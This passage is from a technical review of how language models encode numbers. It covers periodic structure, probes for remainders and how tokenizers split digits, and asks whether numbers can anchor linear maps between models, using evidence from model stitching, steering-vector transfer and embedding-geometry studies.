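This is probably because a linear probe can't combine the classes freely. On the circle for period 10, numbers ending in 3 lie opposite those ending in 8, although both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A linear probe can't group all five such pairs correctly from that circle alone, so it also needs a sufficiently clear pattern with period 5. A model can therefore contain enough information to determine a property, but not in a form that a linear probe or a linear map can use.

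### Changing the text but keeping the spikes

Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited which tokens it could relate to each other. Each change had little effect on the spikes but made the last-digit probe less accurate.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
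| At most 2 number tokens can interact | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number token in each segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.3 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | about 0 |

Swap Numbers replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other documents. This kept realistic sequences, such as consecutive years, but broke the link between each number and the words around it. The large drop in κ suggests that these words provide much of the information about last digits. Relations between numbers also help, since κ rose from 45.0% to 77.2% as more numbers could interact.

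Unigram Replace drew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each one. A model trained on this text could learn only how common each number was. It still developed the spikes, but probes of its representations did no better than chance.

These results weaken the argument that numbers make good anchors because the same digits occur in nearly all training text. For example, 512 may be common in the training text of two models but appear mostly in computer manuals for one and in lists of prices for the other. The models' number embeddings could then have similar spikes but less similar geometry. This is an inference, because Fu and colleagues did not fit maps between models trained on different versions of the text.

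They did test whether the initial training made later learning easier. When they trained the models further on additions of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on Unigram Replace. Separable classes may have helped, but Unigram Replace had also removed nearly everything else a model could learn about numbers from text.

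### Learning from addition alone

Models can also learn separable classes without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held up to three digits, training with either optimizer produced sharp spikes and near-perfect probes for division by 2, 5 and 10.

The reason they give is the carry. To add 617,512 and 204,733, a model can first add the last groups, 512 + 733 = 1,245. It writes 245 and carries 1, then computes 617 + 204 + 1 = 822. Each output token is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000:

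cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. These models used the same table of embeddings for reading and writing tokens, so learning to write the right remainder also shaped the vectors for the numbers they read.

When both numbers and their sum fitted into single tokens, no sum wrapped around at 1,000, and the spectra varied with the optimizer and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance factors. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed memorised its training examples and much later learned to solve new ones, while the model trained from another seed never learned to. Probes stayed near chance in all these runs, so even learning to add did not guarantee separable classes.

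Another experiment used six-digit addition and varied only the token length. Three-digit tokens produced the usual spikes and separable classes, while six-digit tokens produced neither.

The numeral system mattered too. In base 15, "23" means 2 × 15 + 3, so the last digit gives the remainder after division by 15. When a model was trained on six-digit addition in base 15, probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the model developed no consistent spikes, and probes did no better than chance.

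Fu and colleagues believe this is because 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, 2 × 5 and 3 × 5, and 16 is not. But this explanation is incomplete. Carries also occur in base 16, so by their argument about carries, a model trained in base 16 should need remainders after division by 16, which determine whether a number is odd or even. The result is still a useful warning that a remainder isn't easy to learn just because the number system makes it easy to write down.

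### Which remainders occur in existing models

The larger test used eight ready-made models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. For each model, the probes used the embeddings of all numbers below 1,000 that were single tokens, which came to between 819 and 1,000 numbers depending on the model. The table gives κ in percent for each divisor.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
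| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
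| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Probes for division by 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect in all eight models, but the results for 3, 7 and 9 varied greatly. They were near chance in the 300-million-parameter models and both versions of GPT-2. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the table, did well on all three. Size isn't the only factor, since Mamba-2.8B scored much higher for division by 3 than the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B.

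The pattern roughly follows how many digits one needs to find the remainder. The last digit alone determines the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Division by 4 requires the last two digits, and division by 3 or 9 requires every digit, because the remainder depends on their sum (512 has a digit sum of 8, so it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3).

The earlier estimate of 27 directions assumed that number vectors are only sums of one vector per digit. If they were, no linear probe could reliably identify remainders after division by 3, because these depend on the combination of digits. Probes can do so in Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, so the number vectors in those models must have some additional variation. They may therefore cover more directions than GPT-2's, although the probes don't show how many more.

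Fu and colleagues probed the middle-layer activations at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. Across the seven models tested, κ was at least 98.1% for the remainder after division by 10 and between 88.4% and 99.0% for division by 1,000. Division by 10 is the easier test because the last token always contains the last digit. Results for division by 7 stayed at chance, but the test did not include DeepSeek-V3, the only model whose embeddings gave a good result for 7.

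### What a linear map can carry across

Fu and colleagues did not fit any maps between models, so the consequences for anchors are an inference from their probes. Suppose a linear probe on model B computes the score y · u + c. If a map turns a vector x from model A into y = xM + b, the score becomes

(xM + b) · u + c = x · (Mu) + (b · u + c).

Applying an affine map from model A to model B and then a linear probe on B is equivalent to applying a linear probe on A. So if no linear probe can read a remainder in A, an affine map cannot make it linearly readable in B, whichever anchors we use to fit the map. For example, an affine map from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B should carry over last digits but not remainders after division by 3.

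The fit might hide this problem. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have more coordinates than the model has single-token numbers below 1,000, so a map could reproduce the right remainders for all its anchors by memorising them. It would still fail on numbers left out of the fitting, so any test of the map should use those numbers.

Matching spectra don't guarantee a map in both directions either. We can adapt the example with eight numbers by letting one model put the two terms on separate axes and the other add them together:

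| Number | Model A: (r, 3m) | Model B: r + 3m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 6) | 6 |
| 5 | (1, 6) | 7 |
| 6 | (0, 9) | 9 |
| 7 | (1, 9) | 10 |

Apart from the constant term, the spectra of A and B are identical. The term r contributes only at period 2, where 3m contributes nothing, so the spectrum doesn't depend on whether the two share an axis. Adding A's coordinates gives B's vectors exactly, but no affine map can recover A's vectors from B's. In A, the first coordinate separates odd from even numbers perfectly, while in B no linear rule classifies more than five of the eight correctly. The online summary by Fu and colleagues describes the two terms of their construction as lying on independent axes, but the proof works only if they share one, as in model B.

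Matching frequencies, like the 63 that Štefánik and colleagues found, therefore don't guarantee that even an affine map will work.

More direct evidence comes from within a single model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems as text and as images. For each kind of problem, they found 22 directions in a late layer that strongly affected the answer. Swapping two problems' coordinates along these directions usually swapped their answers.

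The directions for text and images differed. Substituting one set for the other, with the same operation, gave only 53.2% of the effect. Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation and a single scale factor to the differences between number vectors, which raised the effect to 91.4% on held-out problems. The rotation alone gave 71.8%, and an unrestricted linear map gave 96.3%.

A map fitted only on numbers can thus carry number information between two sets of directions in a form the model uses. This is much easier than aligning separately trained models, however, because the text and image problems pass through the same layers. The test also covered only arithmetic.

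Models may differ in how much they use the periodic directions. Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves and measured how much of the effect remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, 84% remained, but in Gemma only 23% did. A map between these two models that aligned only the periodic directions would probably miss most of what Gemma uses for arithmetic.

The safest properties to rely on seem to be whether a number is odd or even, its last digit and its approximate size. The probes by Fu and colleagues support the first two in all eight ready-made models. *The Representational Geometry of Number* adds that size and oddness lie along separable linear directions in language models. Whether a number leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 depends only on its last digit, so it is a reasonable check on a map between most models. A remainder after division by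 7 is a reasonable check only if a probe can already read it in both models.

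## When two tokenizers cut the same number differently

Most evidence that models represent numbers alike comes from single-token numbers. But some tokenizers turn 512 into one token and others into three, so two models may have no matching embeddings for it.

### 12345 in three kinds of tokenizer

The simplest tokenizers split every number into single digits, so 12345 becomes five tokens. Others have a token for every number from 0 to 999 and cut longer numbers into groups of three digits. Grouping from the left splits 12345 into 123 and 45, while grouping from the right, as people do when they write 12,345, splits it into 12 and 345.

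A third kind builds its tokens from a sample of text. This method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters, merges the most common pair of neighbours into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. To cut new text, it applies the same merges in the same order. Suppose the only merges that matter here are 1 + 2, then 4 + 5, then 12 + 3. The number 12345 goes through these stages:

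1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 → 12 · 3 · 4 · 5 → 12 · 3 · 45 → 123 · 45

Its neighbour 12346 ends up as 123 · 4 · 6, because no merge joins 4 and 6.

Real tokenizers are just as irregular. GPT-3's tokenizer has a token for 710 but none for 711 (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). GPT-2's has single tokens for only 916 of the first 10,000 integers (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *GeoNum*). Fu and colleagues counted 819 below 1,000, so only about a hundred four-digit numbers have their own token, and these are probably mostly years.

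| Treatment of digits | Models | Single-token numbers from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B | 10 |
| A token for every number up to 999 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi 4, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 |
| Learned merges | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo | 819 in GPT-2 |

A model's family doesn't reliably indicate how its tokenizer splits numbers. Llama switched from single digits to three-digit tokens with its third version, and OLMo dropped learned merges with its second. In February 2024, Singh and Strouse wrote that most frontier models used single digits. By October, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) called three-digit tokens the common choice and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. For a newer model, the safest check is to run the numbers from 0 to 999 through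 its tokenizer and count how many become single tokens.

### Left or right

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left. Singh and Strouse tested whether this affects accuracy by asking the models to add numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. No token contains both digits and a comma, so commas force the tokenizer to group from the right. The table shows one of the problems and the accuracy on all 90.

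| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| Accuracy of GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens of a sum don't line up with those of the two numbers being added if the sum has an extra digit. In a larger test, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of such problems. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, so the benefit probably came from the grouping rather than the commas themselves.

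GPT-3.5 can convert between the two groupings. When Singh and Strouse prompted it to repeat each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. But it didn't overcome the original grouping unless it rewrote the numbers. We therefore can't assume that a model has the same activations for 12345 and 12,345.

### What remains of the anchor list

If the anchors are embeddings, both models need a single token for each number. The counts by Fu and colleagues show how many numbers below 1,000 remain for different pairs of models:

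| Pair of models | Shared single-token numbers | Directions they span after centring, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-2 | 819 | 818 |
| GPT-2 and Mamba-2.8B | 696 to 819 | 818 |
| Llama 3 and Mistral 7B | 10 | 9 |

The third row is a range because Mamba-2.8B has 877 such numbers and its gaps may not coincide with GPT-2's.

Gaps in the list do little harm. Last digits could be read almost perfectly from GPT-2's embeddings even though 181 numbers were missing. Single-digit tokens, however, provide only ten anchors, which leave 99.6% of a rotation's angles undetermined in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Testing the map is also difficult, since each number held out removes a tenth of the anchors.

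Even those ten tokens aren't exact counterparts. In Mistral 7B, the token 7 occurs in 7, 70, 1997 and every other number with a 7 in it. In a model that groups digits in threes from the left, it occurs mainly when 7 stands alone or is left over at the end, as when 1997 is split into 199 and 7. Its embedding therefore serves different purposes in the two models.

Štefánik and colleagues compared only models with a token for each number from 0 to 999, so their results don't cover pairs like Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

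One way around the problem is to write 512 as "5 1 2", so that both models process single digits. But the model with three-digit tokens may not treat this as the number 512. When Singh and Strouse put separators in unusual places, as in 830,208,0, GPT-3.5 often did worse and sometimes added zeros to the end of the number.

### Reading a whole number from its last token

A more promising remedy is to use activations instead of embeddings. The language models discussed here process text from left to right, so the activations can first reflect all of a number's digits at its last token. A researcher could use the activation vector at that token to represent the number, however many tokens the number has.

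This remedy doesn't work in the earliest layers. The last token of 12345 may be 45 or just 5, and the model's layers have to add information about the other digits from the earlier tokens. Levy and Geva found that a number's digits were much harder to read before the third layer. The remedy therefore applies only to activations, while the most direct evidence that models represent numbers alike comes from embeddings.

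Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a long number can be read from its last token. They took BBC news articles published after the models' training data was collected, replaced the numbers in them with numbers two to six tokens long, and trained sinusoidal probes to identify the earlier tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe identified the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which have at least ten digits, and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

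The result also depended on the probe. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, recovered the earlier pieces of numbers only about half the time and no further than two tokens back, even though the information was there.

The tests by Fu and colleagues on numbers up to 999,999 are harder to interpret. For the last three digits, κ was 88 to 92% in the three Llama models. If the numbers were sampled uniformly, about 90% of them had six digits, and splitting a six-digit number into groups of three from either side puts its last three digits into one token. With groups from the left, a probe that could read only the last token would score about 91%, so these results alone don't show that the Llama models combine information from several tokens. The two GPT-2 models scored 98 to 99% with far less regular tokens, which is better evidence that those two models do combine it.

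Tokenizers also differ in whether a token shows that the number has ended, which could affect the vectors. With single-digit tokens, another digit could still follow 5, 1 and 2. With a tokenizer that groups digits from the left, a token with only one or two digits always ends the number. Since activations also reflect predictions about what comes next, the vector for 12 could encode the end of the number in one model but not in the other. Taking the vector one token later, for example at the word "grams", would remove this difference, but that vector would mostly represent grams.

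An experiment could isolate the effect of the cut with fairly little compute. A researcher would collect the last-token vectors for 1,000 to 9,999 from a single model, once with commas and once without, and fit a map between the two sets. Any remaining mismatch would come from how the numbers were written and cut, because both sets come from the same model.

### The same ten-digit circles in Llama and Mistral

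The best evidence that the remedy could work for two different tokenizers comes from Levy and Geva. They studied Llama 3 8B, which uses three-digit tokens, and Mistral 7B, which uses single-digit tokens. They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000 as plain text and took the activations at the last token. They fitted a probe for each digit position on 1,800 numbers and tested it on the other 200.

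Each probe is a table P with two rows, fitted to make the following error as small as possible over the training numbers:

Σ ‖P h − (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))‖²,

where h is the activation vector and t is the digit. The probe thus places the ten possible digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart. For the number 375, the targets are:

| Digit | Angle | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds, 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
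| Tens, 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Units, 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

The probes read a digit from a new vector h by computing Ph and converting its angle back into a digit. On average, from the third layer onward, they got every digit of a number right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors on the 200 test numbers.

The same method's accuracy was mostly below 20% with the numbers written in other bases, though base 5 did somewhat better. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

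Mistral's result is more informative than Llama's because Llama has a single token for about half of these numbers, so the last token is often the whole number. Mistral splits every number above 9 into several tokens, so the probe can recover the earlier digits from the last token only because the model has already combined them there.

Levy and Geva also found that when Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. When it picked the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 6% of the time for the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If it compared the numbers only by their positions on a line, it should have made far more errors when they differed in the units.

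To find out whether Llama uses these circles, they moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 in the problem "375 + 0 =" should make the model answer 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways.

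The experiment doesn't show that the two models' circles have matching geometry. Each probe is fitted to a circle of radius 1, whatever the circle's size in the model, so it can't detect the differences in relative size that would rule out a rotation. The probes also cover only six directions, two for each of the three digits.

### Collecting an anchor vector

Unlike an embedding, an activation depends on the text before the token. The vector for 512 after "The recipe calls for" differs from the vector after "The meeting is in room". Using activations as anchors therefore requires choosing the texts in which the numbers appear.

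Štefánik and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in natural text also worked on simple arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on natural text. A likely reason is that a probe trained on one fixed prompt can rely on patterns that occur only there. A map between two models could also rely on such patterns, so arithmetic prompts would be a risky source of anchors.

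The natural text in that experiment came from eight datasets covering recipes, dates in legal documents, medical codes, and mathematical or reasoning questions. By the listed sizes, about 84% of the texts were mathematical or reasoning questions, which limits the variety, although the researchers may have balanced the groups when training the probes.

The following procedure for collecting anchor vectors is a proposal based on these findings, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

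1. **Choose the numbers.** The numbers from 0 to 999 need at most three tokens even with single digits, so they stay within the range where the probes worked well.
2. **Choose K varied beginnings of sentences.** Only the text before the number affects its vector, so the sentence can stop there.
3. **Put every number after every beginning,** and run both models on the same texts.
4. **Take the vector at the number's last token** from a middle layer. Held-out numbers can help choose the best pair of layers.
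5. **Average each number's vectors over the K texts,** then subtract the overall average.

Using the same texts for every number is important. Suppose the vector for number n after text k is roughly

h(n, k) = m + vₙ + uₖ + e(n, k).

Here m is the average of all the vectors, vₙ is the effect of the number, uₖ is the effect of the text, and e(n, k) is the remainder. Averaging over the texts gives m + vₙ + ū + ēₙ, where ū is the average effect of the texts and ēₙ is the average of the remainders. Subtracting the overall average removes m and ū because they are the same for every number. If the remainders are independent, ēₙ shrinks as 1/√K.

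If each number appeared in different texts, ū would differ from number to number and not cancel. If the texts affect the vectors ten times as strongly as the numbers do, averaging over 100 different texts per number would leave an error of 10/√100 = 1, as large as the effect of the numbers themselves.

Short and long numbers are worth checking separately, even with the same texts. When Levy and Geva plotted the two main directions of variation in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the numbers from 0 to 99 formed a separate arc. If the other model doesn't separate short numbers from long ones in the same way, part of the fit will reflect the numbers' length rather than their values.

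A researcher could also skip the averaging and treat each combination of a number and a text as an anchor. Under the formula above, the texts would contribute up to K − 1 directions beyond those the numbers span. With several thousand varied texts, this could largely solve the coverage problem. But much of the coverage would come from general text, so the map's success would be weak evidence that numbers work as anchors. The researcher could measure the numbers' contribution by fitting a second map on the same texts, each ending in 7. If the second map worked just as well for ordinary words, the other 999 numbers would not have improved the first map's performance on them.

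### Number words and other numerals

Number words can show whether a map holds for quantities or only for strings of digits. Levy and Geva trained probes for Llama 3 8B only on digits, then applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes identified 35 of the 51 words correctly (68.6%). The model therefore represents "twelve" and 12 partly alike, but a probe or map fitted on digits would be much less accurate on words.

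Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of "one" to "ten", leaving out one word at a time. For most models, the probes identified five to eight of the ten left-out words. They did better on days of the week (six of seven) and months (11 of 12). They always missed the first item, even when the researchers reversed the list, which suggests a flaw in the probes rather than in the models. Number words, days and months could supplement the ten digits as anchors for a model like Mistral, but would add only a few dozen items.

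Other writing systems add ways to cut a number. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, so 12345 is written in Chinese characters as one ten-thousand followed by 2,345. Chinese and Japanese texts also use both their own numerals and Western digits. Štefánik and colleagues studied mainly English models and list other writing systems as an open question.

Persian and several other languages have their own digit characters. A tokenizer trained mostly on English may have few tokens for these and may even split a single digit into the bytes that encode it. Using Western digits as anchors avoids the problem if both models have seen enough of them in training.

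### Giving every model the same number code

All these difficulties arise because each model learns its own number vectors from its own tokens. A designer could instead give new models a fixed code for numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, propose such a code, based on the circles found in existing models. They replace every number in a text with the same token, [Num], and add a vector computed from the number to that token's embedding. For each period T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the vector contains the pair

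(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)).

The code for 12345 needs five pairs:

| Period | Position on the circle | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 of 10 | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| 100 | 45 of 100 | (−0.95, 0.31) |
| 1,000 | 345 of 1,000 | (−0.56, 0.83) |
| 10,000 | 2,345 of 10,000 | (0.10, 1.00) |
| 100,000 | 12,345 of 100,000 | (0.71, 0.70) |

The last pair alone would determine the number if the model could read it exactly, but 12345 and 12346 are only 0.0036 degrees apart on that circle, so the model needs the shorter periods to tell them apart. Even shorter periods, such as 1 and 0.1, add digits after the decimal point. To produce a number, the model outputs a pair for each digit, and the program picks the digit whose point on the circle best matches that pair.

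Zhou and colleagues used this encoding to train models from random weights on addition. On six-digit decimals, the models reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 examples, while models using ordinary tokens needed 409,600.

If two models used the code in its simplest form, with zeros in the remaining coordinates, the embedding of a number n would be the embedding of [Num] plus the code for n. Subtracting the average would remove the embedding of [Num], so the number vectors would be identical in both models and would need no map at the input, whatever the length of the numbers. But the code for five-digit numbers occupies only ten coordinates, so the two models could still arrange their words differently in the other coordinates. Their layers could also transform the numbers differently.

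Existing models can't use such a code without further training. To add it to Llama 3.2, Jin and colleagues first train a separate network to encode numbers, then a projection from its output into Llama's embedding space, and finally small changes to Llama's weights. With the 1B model, 68% of answers on one arithmetic test were within 0.1% of the correct value, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. Sharing the number encoder between two models would give paired vectors for any number, but training would also change the models the researcher wanted to compare.

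Levy and Geva's probes suggest a way to use a common code without changing the models. Stack the three probes for model A into a table P_A, which turns an activation vector x into six coordinates, two for each digit. Then fit a table C_B and a constant c that predict model B's vectors from the same six coordinates. The resulting map is

y = C_B P_A x + c.

This method doesn't require the two models to share any tokens, because the digits connect them. But it transfers only six coordinates of each vector, so the coverage problem remains.

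## Linear maps between language models fitted on general text

Researchers who map one language model onto another usually fit the map on ordinary text or words. These maps can already transfer probes, steering vectors and dictionaries of features between models. A map fitted on numbers would have to match these results or offer something the existing maps lack.

### Stitching a small model to a larger one

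In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between a small and a larger model of the same family, using one pair each from Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of web pages, each up to 512 tokens long (128 for Gemma). The models in each pair share a tokenizer, so every token of a text can serve as an anchor.

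Let x be the small model's activation vector for a token and y the larger model's vector for the same token. The researchers trained two maps together, one in each direction:

y ≈ xM + b, and x ≈ yN + c.

The training reduced four errors at once: the error of each map, M and N, and the error after mapping a vector to the other model and back, starting from either model. Reducing the two round-trip errors pushes N towards the inverse of M. N cannot be an exact inverse in both directions because the larger model has more coordinates.

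As a test, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and used its later layers to finish the computation. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Pair | Small model alone | Larger model alone | Starts in small, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
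| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 pair did best. The later layers of GPT-2 medium used the small model's activations about as well as the small model's own later layers do. In the Gemma pair, mapping from the smaller model to the larger one raised the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, so the combined model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 40% of the probability that Gemma 2 9B gives it.

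Chen and colleagues also moved sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Training one is expensive, so reusing it would save a lot of computation. A sparse autoencoder for the small model computes

f = σ(xE + e), then x ≈ fD + d.

The columns of E detect the features, σ sets most of the results to zero, and the rows of D are the feature vectors that the autoencoder adds up. Replacing x with yN + c and mapping the output forward gives an autoencoder for the larger model, with NE in place of E and DM in place of D.

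The moved autoencoders were much worse than the originals. The share of variation they failed to explain rose from 21% to 42% for Gemma and from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, partly because they can only cover as many directions as the smaller model has coordinates. They were still useful as starting points for further training. In the Pythia pair, they reached about 90% explained variation with 30 to 50% less computation than a random start, even after counting the computation used to fit the map.

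Ordinary probes did better. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to the 160M model's mapped activations was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model itself.

### Steering into twenty languages

The steering test shows more clearly where such a map fails. Chen and colleagues took translated speeches from the European Parliament and subtracted a model's average activation on English tokens from its average on tokens in another language, such as German. Adding the German vector should make the model answer English prompts in German. They mapped each vector to the other Gemma model and counted how many of 163 answers were in the intended language. Almost none of the answers were in that language without steering.

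The table gives the percentages for 11 of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
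| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 2B model answered in the intended language 54% of the time with its own vectors and 29% with mapped ones. The 9B model's averages are closer, at 32% and 22%, but the smaller gap overstates how well the map works, because the model's own vectors hardly worked for several languages, including French and Italian, for which the mapped vectors did far better.

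Czech is the clearest failure. Each model's Czech vector worked about half the time in that model, but neither worked in the other. Greek failed in only one direction. Hungarian and Latvian are harder to interpret, because the 9B model's vectors for them didn't work even in that model.

Chen and colleagues found that steering transferred better for languages that were more common in a sample of the same web text. This fits the coverage argument, because fitting text with little Czech provides little information about the directions that distinguish Czech from English. Even a map fitted on millions of tokens of general text can therefore have gaps, and one fitted on a thousand numbers would probably have many more.

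### A map fitted on the vocabulary

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used unembeddings to fit a map without running the models on any text. Unembeddings are the vectors a model uses to score each token as a possible next token. Many models also use these vectors as embeddings, but some learn a separate set.

The researchers sampled 100,000 tokens and used least squares to fit a linear map from one model's unembeddings to another's. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the inner layers of the 1B and 3B models, and used the mapped vectors to steer Llama 3 8B for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. They compared only models from the same family, which share a tokenizer.

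Before fitting anything, they also checked whether the cosines between 20,000 tokens were similar across models. The correlation was high for most pairs of models, but low for Gemma 2. For the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate unembeddings, it was low for the embeddings but high for the unembeddings. Random tokens may therefore look less alike across models when compared by their embeddings than by their unembeddings. This is another reason to be careful with the finding that number embeddings agree more than those of random tokens.

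One of their measurements bears directly on coverage. For a token in GPT-2 medium, they took the 1,200 nearest embeddings and counted how many directions it takes to explain 95% of the variation among them. They call this the token's intrinsic dimension. In the sample they list, the two lowest values belong to numbers:

| Token | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| 56 | 508 |
| 450 | 531 |
| police | 577 |
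| 2018 | 588 |
| East | 596 |
| A random vector, on average | 605 |

Numbers thus seem to lie in a somewhat flatter region than other tokens, which is consistent with the coverage argument. But 508 directions is far more than the 8 of the helix, or the 27 that come from giving each digit in each place its own vector. The neighbours of "56" may include tokens that aren't numbers, and much of the variation may be specific to GPT-2 medium and therefore useless for fitting a map.

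### One rotation and 300 unseen words

The models in these two studies came from the same family and were probably trained on much the same text. Murphy and Brostow compared models from different families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3). They used vectors that describe how a layer influences the output, rather than activations.

Let u be a word's unembedding, and let J be a table that records how the model's final vectors change, on average, when an activation at a given layer changes slightly. Then

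v = Jᵀu

is the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text. Murphy and Brostow call it a J-lens vector.

They first compared 23 models without fitting a map, using each model's table of cosines between the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words. On a scale where 0 means the tables are unrelated and 1 means they are proportional, models from different families scored 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 at a late one. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement. Shuffling the words lowered the score to 0.002.

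They then used 6,000 words to fit maps between 17 of the models, in 56 ordered pairs, each with models from two different families. They tested the maps on 300 words that shared no stem with the first 6,000. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so the researchers measured how the steering changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. They correlated these side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector.

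| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with whitening | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression on unembeddings alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

A plain rotation had 92% of the effect of ridge regression, and whitening closed most of the gap, so the two models differ mainly by a rotation and by how strongly each uses its own axes. At the middle layer, the intended word became the most likely one 95.5% of the time with the rotation, 91.7% with ridge regression, and 98.2% with the model's own vector.

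The result also holds for ordinary activations instead of J-lens vectors, where the side effects had a correlation of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression. Murphy and Brostow also used a rotation fitted on the activations of single words to carry vectors for character traits between chat models. The transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

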